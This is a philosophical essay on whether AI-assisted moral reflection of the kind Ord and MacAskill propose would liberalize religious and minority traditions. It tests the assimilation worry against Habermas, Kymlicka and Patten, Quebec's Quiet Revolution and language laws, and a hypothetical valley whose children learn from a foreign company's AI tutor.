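# Would AI-Assisted Reflection Liberalize Traditions, and Would That Be Assimilation?

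## The proposal, the worry and five questions to ask of each case

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, would work out its values before making irreversible choices, such as how to settle other star systems. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued for it. AI systems could do much of this work by supplying arguments and information, asking questions, or summarizing what other people think. AI-assisted reflection is thinking about one's values with this kind of help.

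The proposal matters to religious communities and others whose way of life is not liberal. Many of them became more liberal as their societies modernized, and a long period of organized questioning might make them more liberal still. Some people would welcome that, but others would see it as a politer form of the old pressure on minorities to live like the majority.

### What Ord and MacAskill propose

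In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord divides humanity's task into three phases. People would first make themselves safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. In the second phase, the long reflection, they would take as long as they needed to work out what a great future would look like. They would build it only after that.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) states the aim more precisely, in passages that the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) reproduces. People would look for the true answer to which future is best. If moral questions have no true answers, they would look for the answer they would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If even that failed, they would seek the best conciliation between the remaining views. Ord guesses that this work would be worth spending centuries or more on.

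MacAskill's numbers are larger. In interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and on another occasion a million years, since humanity may last for billions. He would settle as little as possible beforehand, with participants committing only to things that almost any moral view approves of, such as better knowledge of the world and a greater capacity for empathy. If some disagreements never went away, one part of civilization might pursue art and ordinary flourishing while another pursued pure bliss. MacAskill's more recent essay series, *Better Futures* (2025), written partly with Fin Moorhouse, treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal he calls viatopia. Viatopia is a state of society from which people could steer toward a very good future without yet knowing what it would be.

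Ord wants the debate to reach a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects who happens to hold power. He admits that present-day politics comes nowhere near this standard.

### What AI might do in it

In a small religious community where the elders decide whom the young will marry, an AI system could inform the elders, for example with figures on how such marriages turn out. It could ask them why the parents' wishes count for more than the couple's, or argue for a different rule. It could translate between traditions, explaining to the elders what a neighboring faith means by consent and to the neighbors what the elders mean by duty. It could summarize what the members think, including the young ones who keep quiet at meetings. Or it could reason on the community's behalf, working through the question alone and delivering a verdict.

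These kinds of help differ greatly in how much of the thinking they leave to the people whose values are at stake. In the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill suggests that AI systems could do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people would still judge what is right and wrong. He says it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell the machines to find out what is right and then do it, though he allows that people might hand over decisions gradually, over a very long time.

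The 2025 essays describe help on a much larger scale. AI could clear away factual mistakes and the reasoning errors that people recognize as soon as someone points them out. It could find considerations that no human would have thought of. Each person could also run billions of simulations of their own reflection, from various starting points, to see what they would think after millions of years.

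A simulated verdict is harder for people to use in their own reasoning than a fact or a question. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many people would see their idealized selves as alien and ignore the advice. They write that even laying out the arguments might not move the listener, and they compare the task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An elder who is told only that a wiser version of himself would let the young choose has no reasons for that conclusion. If he gets a fact or a hard question, he can at least look for the answer in his own scriptures. But someone still has to choose the fact or question, and that choice can also steer him.

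### The worry, step by step

In this report, a tradition is a body of belief and practice that a community hands down while arguing over what it requires. A tradition liberalizes when its members gain more freedom to question, revise or leave inherited beliefs and roles. A church that stops punishing people who leave has liberalized, even if it keeps every doctrine. Assimilation happens when a group loses its distinct way of life and takes on that of a more powerful group, by force or by pressure.

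In these terms the argument goes as follows:

1. The long reflection favors people who question what they have inherited and judge arguments for themselves.
2. Questioning and individual judgement are liberal habits.
3. People who practice these habits for long enough will give one another more room to question, revise or leave, at home as well as in the debate.
4. So traditions whose members take part will drift toward liberalism.
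5. After enough drift, those members may live much as the liberal majority lives, which is the result that policies of assimilation once aimed at.

The claim about whom the reflection favors has good support. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), quotes MacAskill's view that moral beliefs improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy, and through persuasion that relies on them. MacAskill adds that some forms of free speech would be crucial. A critical blog post, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), quotes his preference for "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values over parochial and unreflective ones, and objects that he pays too little attention to conscience. The objection has some force here, because a believer who holds to a conviction out of conscience may look to everyone else in the debate like someone who has failed to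 explore. *Reading List Preview* adds that participants who come to think that only unreflective people could disagree with them may lose sympathy for those people altogether.

Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in a libertarian magazine, argues that these habits are liberal, and the reviewer approves of them. The reviewer reports that MacAskill likens his own call for political experiment to John Stuart Mill's argument that individual liberty and free expression let the best ideas win. MacAskill also favors free speech and fairly free migration, and the reviewer finds the future he hopes for close to what liberal institutions have been doing for two centuries. Philosophers of education had already met the same problem in the classroom. *Liberal indoctrination and the problem of community* (1997) defends liberal education but concedes that teaching by critical exposure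 also trains students into a particular style of belief, which is what many conservative communitarians fear. The paper argues that redefining "indoctrination" does not remove this training. An AI assistant that always lays out several positions and asks the user which is most convincing likewise gives the user practice in treating belief as a personal choice, whatever the positions are.

Still, people can question a tradition without making it more liberal. Scholars of a religious law may dispute a ruling for centuries without anyone supposing that an ordinary member is free to ignore it. Such questioning is often very demanding, but it gives nobody an easier way to leave the community. For the worry to hold, the reflection would also have to weaken whatever authority settles such disputes, and that depends on how people set up the reflection.

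The inference from habits in the debate to freedom at home is weaker. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people may accept only a process of reflection that holds some starting belief fixed, such as a specific religion. Politicians already do something similar when they appoint advisers who share their worldview. A community could ask for an AI tutor that treats its scripture as settled. Its members might then become better informed and more consistent without becoming more liberal, or they might even become stricter if consistency required it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that people with different starting points would converge on the same values.

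The past doesn't settle the matter either. Prevailing values have become more liberal over the last few centuries, but MacAskill and Moorhouse list several explanations other than better thinking. The shift may have been a single trend that could easily have been a different one, for instance if China had industrialized first. Industrial economies may favor societies with liberal views. World trade may reward conformity. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill says the best moral arguments have only a weak influence on what people believe, and he wants the long reflection partly to give them a chance to have an effect. Hanson opposes the long reflection because he fears that any power strong enough to protect it could end up freezing values in place, but he also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far. If they are right, this liberalization is poor evidence about what reflection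 would do to a tradition.

### A prediction and a judgement

The claim that AI-assisted reflection would liberalize traditions is a prediction that evidence can make more or less likely. Calling the change assimilation is a judgement about how it came about and what the community lost, so a tradition could liberalize without being assimilated, or be assimilated without liberalizing.

The community whose elders arrange the marriages could liberalize without being assimilated. If its scholars searched the old commentaries with an AI system's help, they might find that earlier generations required the bride's consent and persuade the elders to restore the rule. Young women could then refuse a match, and the community would keep its language, worship and courts.

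Suppose instead that the same community lives beside a larger, equally strict people who control the schools and the jobs. Within two generations, its members have assimilated without becoming any freer. They speak the neighbors' language, pray at the neighbors' shrines and marry whomever the neighbors' elders choose.

In the hard cases, both things seem to happen at once, and judging these cases requires some account of how much people can fairly be expected to change to share a common life.

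### Habermas's two levels of assimilation

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offered such an account for immigrants in an essay in Taylor, Appiah and colleagues' *Multiculturalism* (1994). He distinguishes two levels of assimilation. At the first, immigrants accept the principles of the constitution, as the country's citizens understand them, and the way people there conduct public argument. At the second, they adopt the local way of life, including its practices and customs. His example of stopping at the first level is United States immigration policy. His example of the second is Prussian policy toward Polish immigrants under Bismarck, which mostly aimed to turn them into Germans.

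Habermas argues that a democratic state may require only the first level, and can realistically expect even that only from the second generation. Citizens of a complex society no longer share one idea of the good life. They are united by agreement on fair procedures for making laws and exercising power, so the state has to protect only that agreement. If it demands the second level, the majority is using public power to favor its own culture over others with an equal claim. Immigrants who keep their traditions and become citizens will, in turn, gradually widen the country's understanding of its own constitution.

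By the definition given earlier, only the second level is assimilation, since people can assent to a constitution and still keep their way of life. But even the first level would require some traditions to change a good deal, because Habermas asks believers to accept that other people can reasonably disagree. He does not ask them to treat their faith as a hypothesis that might turn out false, but he would exclude worldviews he calls fundamentalist, meaning those that leave no room for reflection on their relation to rival worldviews.

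Habermas was writing about states, and his distinction is harder to maintain in a long reflection. A state can leave its citizens' ideas of the good life alone, but a long reflection would examine those ideas. Its rules of argument, which belong to the first level, would therefore apply directly to marriage, worship and the raising of children, which belong to the second. Much would then depend on what the participants had to produce at the end. A compromise between surviving traditions, which both Ord and MacAskill allow for, would require far less of them than a single final answer.

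### Five questions

A judgement about assimilation therefore has to look at particulars, and the same five questions can be put to any case.

- Was the change free of coercion? Laws and threats plainly count against it, and heavy economic pressure may as well.
- Were its reasons the tradition's own? Members should be able to justify the change by standards that they already accepted.
- Who set the alternatives? People can choose freely from a list and still have had no say in what went on it.
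- Did the community and its institutions continue? A group may alter its beliefs and carry on as a group, or it may dissolve into its neighbors.
- Could members have refused? Consent means little if staying out was never a real possibility.

The question about refusal is especially awkward for the long reflection. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, and *Reading List Preview* observes that most people alive during the Renaissance took no part in it. A community that declined to take part in the long reflection could find that others had settled humanity's future without it.

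The five questions come from the philosophers, theologians and social scientists who have argued over the nine cases that follow, and who disagree about which questions matter. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka separates a culture's existence from its character at a given time, which gives special weight to whether the community continued. Others care more about where the reasons for change came from, or about who could say no.

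The answers can also conflict within a single case. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy in the nineteenth century until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of the practice. Coercion played a part in the change, and the government had set the Church's alternatives. But the Church changed the rule through revelation, its own method, and it survived. People who look first at the coercion will call this at least partly assimilation, while those who look first at the community's survival will be more hesitant to call it that.

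## Quebec after 1960: a culture that changed its values and continued

Kymlicka's main example of a culture that changed its character and survived is Quebec, Canada's mostly French-speaking province. In the 1960s, a period Canadians call the Quiet Revolution, Quebecers ended the Catholic Church's control of their schools and hospitals. Many stopped going to Mass, and they began having far fewer children. They also became more insistent that they were a nation.

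### What changed

Before 1960, the Catholic Church did much of what a government does elsewhere. It controlled French Canadians' schools and hospitals and guided many of their unions, cooperatives and periodicals, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Secularism in Quebec*. In 1951 the province had one priest, friar or nun for every 90 Catholics. A Comment podcast episode describes the Church of that time as the state of a stateless nation. The faith also marked who belonged. In 1905 the historian and politician Thomas Chapais called a French Canadian who had given up Catholicism "a monstrosity."

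According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Quiet Revolution*, Quebec was already urban and highly industrialized in 1960, but the conservative Union Nationale party had governed it since 1944. In June 1960 the Liberals under Jean Lesage won 51 seats to the Union Nationale's 43. The new government set up a public hospital network in 1961. A commission led by a priest, Monsignor Alphonse-Marie Parent, recommended a department of education, and the government created one in 1964 over the Church's resistance. Another 1964 law ended married women's legal status as minors. The province's budget grew from $745 million in 1960–61 to $2.1 billion in 1966–67.

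The Church was weaker than it looked. By the 1960s it could no longer afford to run the schools, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Quiet Revolution (Plain-Language Summary)*. But religion left public institutions slowly. Quebec organized its school boards by religion until the late 1990s, when it regrouped them by language, and a crucifix hung in the legislature until 2019.

Churchgoing changed little for a few years and then dropped. Pinto gives weekly Mass attendance as 88 percent in 1957, 85 percent in 1965 and 65 percent in 1970. Christianity Today's *Quebec's Bishops Hope Their Dwindling Church Will Rebound* (1984) repeats lower figures that the bishops gave the Pope, with 60 percent attending regularly in 1960 and 25 percent in the early 1980s. Both sets of figures fall steeply. People often overstate their churchgoing in surveys, which may explain some of the gap between the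 two.

Some older Quebec Catholics had stopped attending church regularly before 1975, but most of the later decline came from their children. In surveys reported in *La religion à la carte au Québec* (Bibby and Archambault, 2008), 59 percent of Catholics born before 1946 attended at least monthly in 1975, and 53 percent still did in 2005. Among those born between 1946 and 1965, the share fell from 31 percent to 12 percent over the same period.

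Those children rarely joined another religion, and most still called themselves Catholic. In the 1961 census, 88 percent of Quebecers gave Catholicism as their religion, and in 2001, 83 percent did. In 2005, among Catholics who went to Mass less than once a month, 89 percent believed in God and 71 percent believed that Jesus was his divine son. Of these less observant Catholics, 90 percent accepted divorce and 94 percent accepted contraception. They had kept much of the creed while treating the Church's rules about family life as optional.

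Births fell even faster than attendance. The Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Total fertility rate and fertility rate by age group of mother, Quebec* records 4.09 children per woman in 1957, 3.86 in 1960, 2.09 in 1970 and 1.36 in 1987. The preliminary figure for 2024 is 1.33. Birth rates were dropping across the Western world in the 1960s, so the Church's loss of authority can explain only part of the decline.

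Quebec's French speakers had defined themselves by their faith, but their sense of nationhood grew stronger as that faith weakened. In 1962 the Liberals won a second election on a plan to nationalize the private electricity companies, and "masters in our own house" became the motto of their whole program. French-speaking engineers and managers at the enlarged public company, Hydro-Québec, could now work entirely in French. René Lévesque, the minister behind the plan, later founded a party to seek Quebec's sovereignty, and a small group turned to terrorism. People who had called themselves French Canadians increasingly called themselves Québécois. Unions changed their names too. La Révolution tranquille's *The Decline of Religion* mentions that the Confederation of Catholic Workers of Canada became the Confederation of National Trade Unions.

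The two developments reinforced each other. *Postcolonial imaginaries in the West* links the removal of the Church from public life to an anticolonial nationalism whose supporters saw the Church as an obstacle to economic development and self-rule. They saw secularizing Quebec as a way to defend it against English Canada.

### Who made the change

Nobody put Quebec's Catholics under the kind of pressure that the U.S. government had put on the Mormons. Voters elected the reformers, then re-elected them, and no law kept anyone from Mass. The Church lost its schools against its will, but its own parishioners had elected the government that took them.

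It is harder to say whether the reasons for the change came from within the tradition, because there were so many of them. A monsignor had led the inquiry into the schools. The Second Vatican Council, the meeting of Catholic bishops from 1962 to 1965, dropped the doctrine that a state should be built around religion. Palard (2021), in *Impétueuse en France, tranquille au Québec*, even asks whether the revolutions in France and Quebec both came out of a Catholic "matrix." But many women were rejecting the authority of husbands and priests, and more and more people thought the Church was hostile to women. The clergy of 1950 would not have recognized that complaint as Catholic reasoning, although a Catholic feminist might have put it in Catholic terms.

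The alternatives came mainly from within the culture. French-speaking politicians and a rising French-speaking middle class wrote the program and argued about it with other French speakers.

Individuals could refuse the changes, but whole communities could not. Older Catholics kept going to church. Rural districts, which the reforms had hardly touched, helped return the Union Nationale to power in 1966 with 56 seats on 41 percent of the vote, but its leader, Daniel Johnson, continued the reforms. That left parishes that wanted the old school system with nobody to vote for.

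That leaves the question of whether the community continued, on which philosophers have disagreed since Kymlicka first used the example.

### Why a culture matters, on Kymlicka's account

Kymlicka set out his argument in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989) and developed it in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He starts from each individual's interest in leading a good life. According to Peetush's *Kymlicka, Multiculturalism, and Non-Western Nations* (2003), Kymlicka thinks such a life must meet two conditions. People must lead it by their own beliefs about what is valuable, and they must be free to revise those beliefs, since they may be mistaken. These conditions are why liberals care about freedom of speech and religion.

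But freedom to choose is of little use without options, and the options have to mean something to the person choosing. A girl in Quebec in 1950 could become a nun because there were convents, and she could weigh that life against marriage or teaching because people around her understood what a nun gives up and what she gains. In a country without convents, she wouldn't have had the option. If her neighbors had thought nuns were cranks, the option would have meant something different to her and been much less attractive. A culture provides both the possible lives and the understanding that lets people compare them, which Kymlicka calls a context of choice.

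In the 1989 book, Kymlicka connects the point to the work of John Rawls, the American philosopher whose theory of justice dominated the field. Rawls had listed "primary goods," things that people need whatever else they want, such as liberties, income and self-respect. Kymlicka argues that secure membership in a culture belongs on the list. *Culture and the Abstract Individual* (Bogoros, 1994) reconstructs two grounds for his claim. Membership supplies people's options, and it supports their self-respect, because people find it easier to believe in what they are doing when others around them value it.

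In the 1995 book, the cultures that can do this are societal cultures, which offer "meaningful ways of life across the full range of human activities" (quoted in Perry 2014, *Autonomy, Culture and Nationality in Will Kymlicka's Liberal Multiculturalism*). A societal culture covers schooling, work, worship and leisure, and it usually has its own territory and language. A shared cuisine or set of holidays would not be enough. The cultures that meet this description are mostly those of nations, including minority nations such as the Québécois.

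The last step appeals to equality. Members of a majority get a secure culture without asking, because the courts, schools and offices already operate in their language. A minority can lose its culture through other people's decisions, so it may claim what Kymlicka calls external protections against the larger society, such as self-government. He does not allow internal restrictions, which a group uses to stop its members from questioning its customs. The argument rests on members' freedom to choose and revise, so it cannot consistently be used to take that freedom away.

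In Kymlicka's view, members have a claim to the existence of their culture but not to its present character. He uses "character" to mean the values, norms and institutions that people happen to have at a given time, including their churches and political parties. The culture itself is the community, or "cultural structure," which can outlast all of these. He thinks it is proper for the character to change when the members choose differently, but that they are wronged when outsiders' choices endanger the community's survival. His example is the Quiet Revolution, in which Quebecers revised nearly everything in the character of their society and, in his view, the society survived.

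Kymlicka also admits in the 1995 book that as a culture liberalizes, its members come to have more in common with people of other nations and share less that is distinctively their own. He does not count this as the loss of a culture, and he sees no conflict between it and a strong national identity. He treats whether outsiders may push a nation toward such changes as a separate question, and is cautious about it. Ireland gives some support to his view of liberalization. Callan, in *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, points out that the country has become far more like England since independence than it was under British rule, and that most Irish people either approve or don't much mind.

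If Kymlicka is right, a minority that comes to share the liberal majority's opinions has not, for that reason alone, been assimilated.

Létourneau (2017), in *'Silent Revolution'*, describes a society still revising its idea of itself, as young people switch easily between French and English and more of the population comes from abroad. Some Quebecers fear that if the province keeps changing its reference points, it will cease to exist as a distinct society. Now that the Church is no longer at the center of life, that distinctness depends heavily on French, though about 94 percent of Quebec's inhabitants can hold an ordinary conversation in it.

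### Can a community survive the loss of what made it one?

Chapais, who made the remark about monstrosities, would have rejected Kymlicka's distinction. If being Catholic is part of being French Canadian, then a French-speaking population that stops practicing Catholicism becomes a different people, even though it lives in the same place.

Philosophers have made more careful versions of this objection. Kymlicka says that people need their particular culture because it makes their options meaningful. Bogoros replies, in a master's thesis, that a culture's values and customs give the options their meaning, and these belong to its character rather than its structure. The convent was a serious option for a girl in 1950 because her neighbors were Catholics, and the continuation of a French-speaking community would not have been enough to make it one. A government that protected only the structure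 would therefore not keep people's options meaningful, which is Kymlicka's reason for protecting the culture.

Kymlicka has a fair answer to part of this, which is that a community must have some character but need not keep the same one forever. The girl's granddaughter also has options, which she understands in French through Quebec's schools and newspapers. Bogoros shows that people cannot live in a structure without a character, but not that a structure ends whenever its character changes.

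Peetush's examples are harder to answer in this way. Many Tibetan Buddhists regard compassion and the absence of any desire to harm as part of what a person is, prior to any choice. Many Aboriginal people in Canada speak of the land in similar terms. Peetush quotes a Blackfoot chief who said his people could no more sell the land than the lives of men and animals. Suppose such a community reflected for a few decades and came to treat its land as real estate. Even if its members still lived in the same valley and spoke the same language, an elder who said the people had ended would not simply be misusing the word "people."

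The objection is therefore stronger for some communities than for others. Quebec had a language, a territory and a provincial government to hold it together when the Church no longer did. A religious community scattered among its neighbors may have little besides its beliefs and practices, and if it loses these it may have no "structure" left. Perry points out that Kymlicka treats national minorities as societal cultures even when they have no government or schools of their own, but doesn't treat religions the same way. Perry thinks Kymlicka cannot explain why. Many of the traditions that might take part in a long reflection are religions.

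Even for Quebec, it is not obvious which community is supposed to have continued. *Liberalism and the Problem of Cultural Membership (1991)* points out that before 1960, French-speaking Catholics in Ontario and Manitoba could see themselves as belonging to the same nation as those in Quebec, because language and religion defined it. When the provincial government replaced the Church as the nation's leader, living in Quebec became almost a condition of membership. French speakers elsewhere had to think of themselves as Franco-Ontarians or Franco-Manitobans, and they came to depend on the federal government for protection. The change in the community's character therefore changed its boundaries, and a Franco-Manitoban in 1970 had some reason to feel excluded from the nation he had belonged to.

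Callan worries that Kymlicka's distinction neglects institutions. In the passage that introduces it, Kymlicka seems to require only that a population continue through time for its culture to survive. By that standard, China's culture survived the Cultural Revolution, when Mao Zedong's supporters attacked the country's traditions and officials in the 1960s and 1970s, just as well as Quebec's survived the Quiet Revolution. But China's institutions broke down, and people caught in the chaos lost the framework that was supposed to help them choose. Quebec's courts, elections and businesses kept working while opinions changed. Callan concludes that some of a culture's content has to persist, and he thinks the later idea of a societal culture, which stresses institutions, is a clear improvement.

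The same could apply to change through reflection. Suppose a community's members, helped by AI systems, decided within a few years that their courts, schools and clergy all rested on bad arguments. They might end up with very liberal opinions but fewer real choices than before, because nothing had replaced the places where they used to work, marry and settle their quarrels.

### Patten's repair: who brought up the next generation?

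The political philosopher Alan Patten agrees with Kymlicka about Quebec but thinks Kymlicka never explained how to tell a changed culture from a vanished one. In the 1989 book, Kymlicka himself calls the definition of a cultural community a "vexed problem." Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, tries to solve it without going back to a list of essential beliefs. Such a list would fail because people within a culture disagree with one another and agree with many outsiders.

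Patten first argues that a culture can disappear even when its members choose the changes themselves. He is rejecting an idea he finds in Kymlicka's remarks about choice, that a culture continues when its members choose the changes and disappears when outsiders impose them. His counterexample comes from the biologist John Terborgh. Misael, a Machiguenga man from the Peruvian Amazon, is famous at home for his skill with a bow. He moves his family to the river port of Boca Manu for its better school, although he has to take menial work there. His children will grow up speaking Spanish among people who are not Machiguenga. If enough families do the same, the culture will be gone in a generation or two, though no one forced them to leave.

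Terborgh thought the loss was the skills and ways of thinking that the children would not have. Patten objects that the Machiguenga had been changing for centuries through contact with the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries and rubber companies. He thinks the decisive fact is who will bring up the children. They will get most of their beliefs and habits from strangers in Boca Manu, who will be their teachers, employers, neighbors and perhaps spouses, rather than from other Machiguenga in the village.

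According to Patten's social lineage account, a culture continues as long as its existing members control the socialization of newcomers, mainly children. He uses "socialization" to mean everything that shapes people's beliefs and values, including families, schools, workplaces, the media and the language itself. Members control an institution if they hold most of its important positions, or if most of the other participants began life in the same culture, or both. A school run by Machiguenga teachers would qualify, and a school full of Machiguenga children might qualify to some extent even if the teachers came from elsewhere.

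On this account, two people share a culture to the extent that they were shaped by the same formative influences, and that those influences differ from the ones that shaped other people. Patten compares this with the way many biologists define a species. Members of a species vary too much to be defined by a list of traits, so biologists look for lines of descent that have been reproductively separate from others. Likewise, a culture is defined by its line of descent, so its members can believe almost anything.

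Quebec passes this test easily. French-speaking Quebecers brought up the generation that made the Quiet Revolution, and that generation brought up the next. When the provincial government took over the schools from the Church, control passed from one group of French-speaking Quebecers to another. In some ways the community's control grew, since Hydro-Québec gave French speakers a large workplace run in their own language. Quebec's later language laws, under which most immigrants' children attend French schools, are an attempt to keep that control as the population changes.

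The account also applies to the Franco-Manitobans. Patten points out that one culture can have two successors. For example, the French of 1800 and the French Canadians of 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600, although by then the two were clearly different. In the same way, the Québécois and the French speakers of Manitoba could both continue the French Canadian culture of 1950. Kymlicka's critic is right that the old community split, but that doesn't mean its culture ended.

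The account doesn't measure what happened to Quebec's Catholicism. Patten asks whether Quebecers formed the next generation of Quebecers, and they did. But the attendance figures suggest that most of the practicing Catholics among them failed to form a next generation of practicing Catholics. A bishop and a nationalist could agree on every fact about the 1960s and still disagree about whether their tradition had survived, because the bishop would mean Catholicism and the nationalist would mean Quebec's culture.

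The account may also be circular, because to find out whether a culture's members control a school, one must already know who the members are. The political theorist William James Booth raised an objection of this kind, and also objected to the account's moral implications and its usefulness. In *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values*, Patten (2013) replies that all of these objections fail. In practice, one can start with a generation whose membership nobody disputes and trace its influence forward. That works for the Quebec of 1950, but less well for a group whose boundaries were already in dispute at the starting point.

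### A valley with two possible schools

In a hypothetical mountain valley, 20,000 people have their own language, church and courts. Women there cannot inherit land, and anyone who leaves the church loses the right to draw water from the common canals. The villagers begin to use AI systems to prepare for their assemblies. The systems look up old rulings, work out what a change would cost, and present each side with the objections it has been avoiding. After twenty years of argument, the assemblies let women inherit land and let people who leave the church keep their water rights. Throughout, the valley's own parents, priests and teachers raise its children.

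Kymlicka and Patten would both say, for much the same reasons as in Quebec, that the valley's culture has continued even though it has become more liberal.

Now suppose the valley has trouble finding teachers. The parents vote to use an AI tutor from a foreign company, and from the age of four each child spends most of the day talking with it alone. The tutor speaks the valley's language perfectly and knows all the hymns. The company's employees decide how it answers a girl who asks why her brother will get the farm. When these children grow up, they pass the same two reforms by the same majorities.

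On Kymlicka's account, there may well be continuity here too. The members still use their language, church, courts and assemblies, and they have more freedom to choose than their grandparents had. They adopted the reforms themselves, as their parents had adopted the tutor. Kymlicka objects when outsiders' decisions endanger a culture's survival, but this one is doing fairly well by his measure of survival.

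Patten's account suggests a break in the culture's continuity, because outsiders now hold the most important position in the children's education. The parents agreed to this, but Patten says a culture's transmission is disrupted whether its members lose control of it or choose to give it up, as Misael did. If the company supplies the same tutor to children in forty other countries, the valley's children also lose part of what made their upbringing distinctive.

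The break need not be complete, because families, priests and neighbors still spend evenings and holidays with the children. If the children used the tutor together in a classroom, they would also shape one another, and Patten's definition gives some weight to that influence. Studying alone would remove it, so whether the children study together could matter as much as anything in the software.

It may seem odd that two valleys with the same laws, language and opinions could differ in whether their culture survived. An even odder consequence is that a foreign tutor that taught the old inheritance rule with perfect accuracy would still disrupt the culture's transmission, while local teachers who turned every pupil into an atheist would not. People who love the valley for its church will think this is backwards, and for them the objection about character is as strong as before.

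But control matters in practice, whatever one thinks of Patten's definition. If the valley's parents dislike what a local teacher says about the farm, they can argue with her after church, and she has to go on living among them. The company can change its tutor's answer overnight, for every child at once, and the parents may not find out. The valley could use the same software and keep its culture's line of descent intact if its own teachers decided what the tutor taught, checked each new version and could switch it off.

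## Quebec's language laws: does a culture have a right to survive?

By the 1970s, French-speaking Quebecers could no longer count on the province's next generation growing up in French. They were having far fewer children than before, and most immigrants sent theirs to English schools. About 85 percent of pupils whose first language was neither French nor English went to English schools in the early 1970s. Their parents chose these schools because English led to better jobs in Montreal and to jobs almost anywhere else on the continent, and few of them had anything against French.

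Quebec responded with language laws that philosophers still argue about. The laws are meant to ensure cultural survival, meaning that the culture continues through future generations and doesn't merely remain available to people now alive.

### Schools, businesses and signs

The Parti Québécois, which Lévesque had founded to seek sovereignty, won power in 1976 and passed Bill 101, the Charter of the French Language, the next year. Children in publicly funded schools now had to study in French until the end of secondary school. The main exception was for children with a parent who had gone to an English primary school in Quebec. Companies with at least fifty employees had to make French their normal working language, and shops could put up signs only in French.

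Judges and later governments have changed all of these rules. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms (1982) extended the school exception to citizens' children if a parent had gone to primary school in English anywhere in Canada. In 1988 the country's Supreme Court struck down the ban on other languages on signs, but said Quebec could require French on every sign. Quebec brought back French-only signs outdoors by using the notwithstanding clause of the Canadian Charter, which lets a legislature override certain rights for five years at a time. In 1993 the province allowed other languages again, as long as French was much more prominent.

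Bill 96 (2022) extended the workplace requirements to companies with 25 employees, limited places in the English-language CEGEPs (public colleges between secondary school and university), and made French the usual language for the government's dealings with the public. The Link's *Quebec election information distributed solely in French* reports that, under Bill 96, voters received information about the 2026 election only in French, and that a court case brought only minor changes. In June 2026 the government introduced a bill that would apply much of the French-language charter to adult and vocational courses, according to Global News' *Quebec tables bill to extend French language rules to adult education*.

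The Parti Québécois has since returned to power. During the campaign, it promised to extend Bill 101 to the CEGEPs and to the children of temporary immigrants, as Martin (2026) reported in *Le PQ blâme la CAQ pour le déclin du français*. The province's language commissioner supports the CEGEP proposal, according to Boudreau (2026) in *Le commissaire à la langue française en faveur de la loi 101*. The new premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, gave his inaugural address on December 2. His main promises were to cut immigration and defend the province against Ottawa, according to CP24's *Quebec premier promises in speech to cut immigration, defend province against Ottawa* (2026).

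A court ruling a few days earlier also matters for the language laws, because it concerned the notwithstanding clause, which Bill 96 relies on. In *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), six of seven justices of the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec had validly used the clause for Bill 21, which forbids some public employees to wear religious symbols at work. Four justices held that courts may still declare such a law inconsistent with the Charter, even when it stays in force. An override lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, so Quebec will have to decide about Bill 96 in 2027 (Mach, 2026, *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*). The clause can't override the Charter's guarantee of minority-language schooling.

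The school rules have worked as intended. About nine in ten pupils whose first language is neither French nor English now attend French schools.

### Taylor: creating people who will want to speak French

Charles Taylor, a philosopher from Montreal, defended these laws in "The Politics of Recognition," the main essay in *Multiculturalism*, a collection edited by Amy Gutmann. He wrote it after the failure of the Meech Lake Accord, a proposed constitutional amendment that would have recognized Quebec as a "distinct society" and let judges consider that when interpreting Canadians' rights. Many people elsewhere in Canada objected that rights should mean the same thing in every province, and the accord failed in 1990.

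Taylor traces this objection to a view of liberalism that he finds most clearly in the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin distinguishes people's ideas about what makes a life good from their commitment to treat one another fairly whatever those ideas are. He thinks a liberal society unites around the commitment to fairness and takes no official position on the good life. If it took one, it would be treating the views of citizens who disagreed as counting for less.

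Quebec's governments do take a position, which is that the flourishing of French culture is good. A follower of Dworkin might still try to accept the laws by treating French as a resource, like clean air, that the state maintains in case individuals want it. Taylor thinks this fits some federal bilingualism measures but misses the point of Quebec's laws, because Quebec also wants to ensure that there will be people who wish to use French. Policies of survival, he writes, "actively seek to create members of the community." A girl whose parents moved from Lisbon to Montreal in 1980 had no existing wish to speak French that the law could serve. She learned it at school, and any attachment to it came later.

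Taylor argues that a society with such a goal can still be liberal, depending on how it treats people who don't share the goal. It must never infringe the rights to life, liberty, due process, free speech and the free practice of religion. A government may restrict other important freedoms if it has a strong reason. He includes the choice of language on a shop sign among these, and thinks it dangerous to call that choice a fundamental right.

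Canadian law shows how hard that distinction is to maintain. The Supreme Court had struck down the sign rule as a breach of free expression, which is close to one of the rights on Taylor's own list. He also thinks legislatures should not be able to override fundamental rights, but the clause Quebec used to keep its French-only signs can override freedom of religion too. Quebec used it that way in Bill 21, which Taylor spoke against.

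The school law also restricts the people whose culture it protects. Most French-speaking parents cannot choose an English public school, while many English-speaking parents can choose either kind. In Kymlicka's terms, this makes the law partly an internal restriction. It is mild, though, because French speakers remain free to question anything, including the law.

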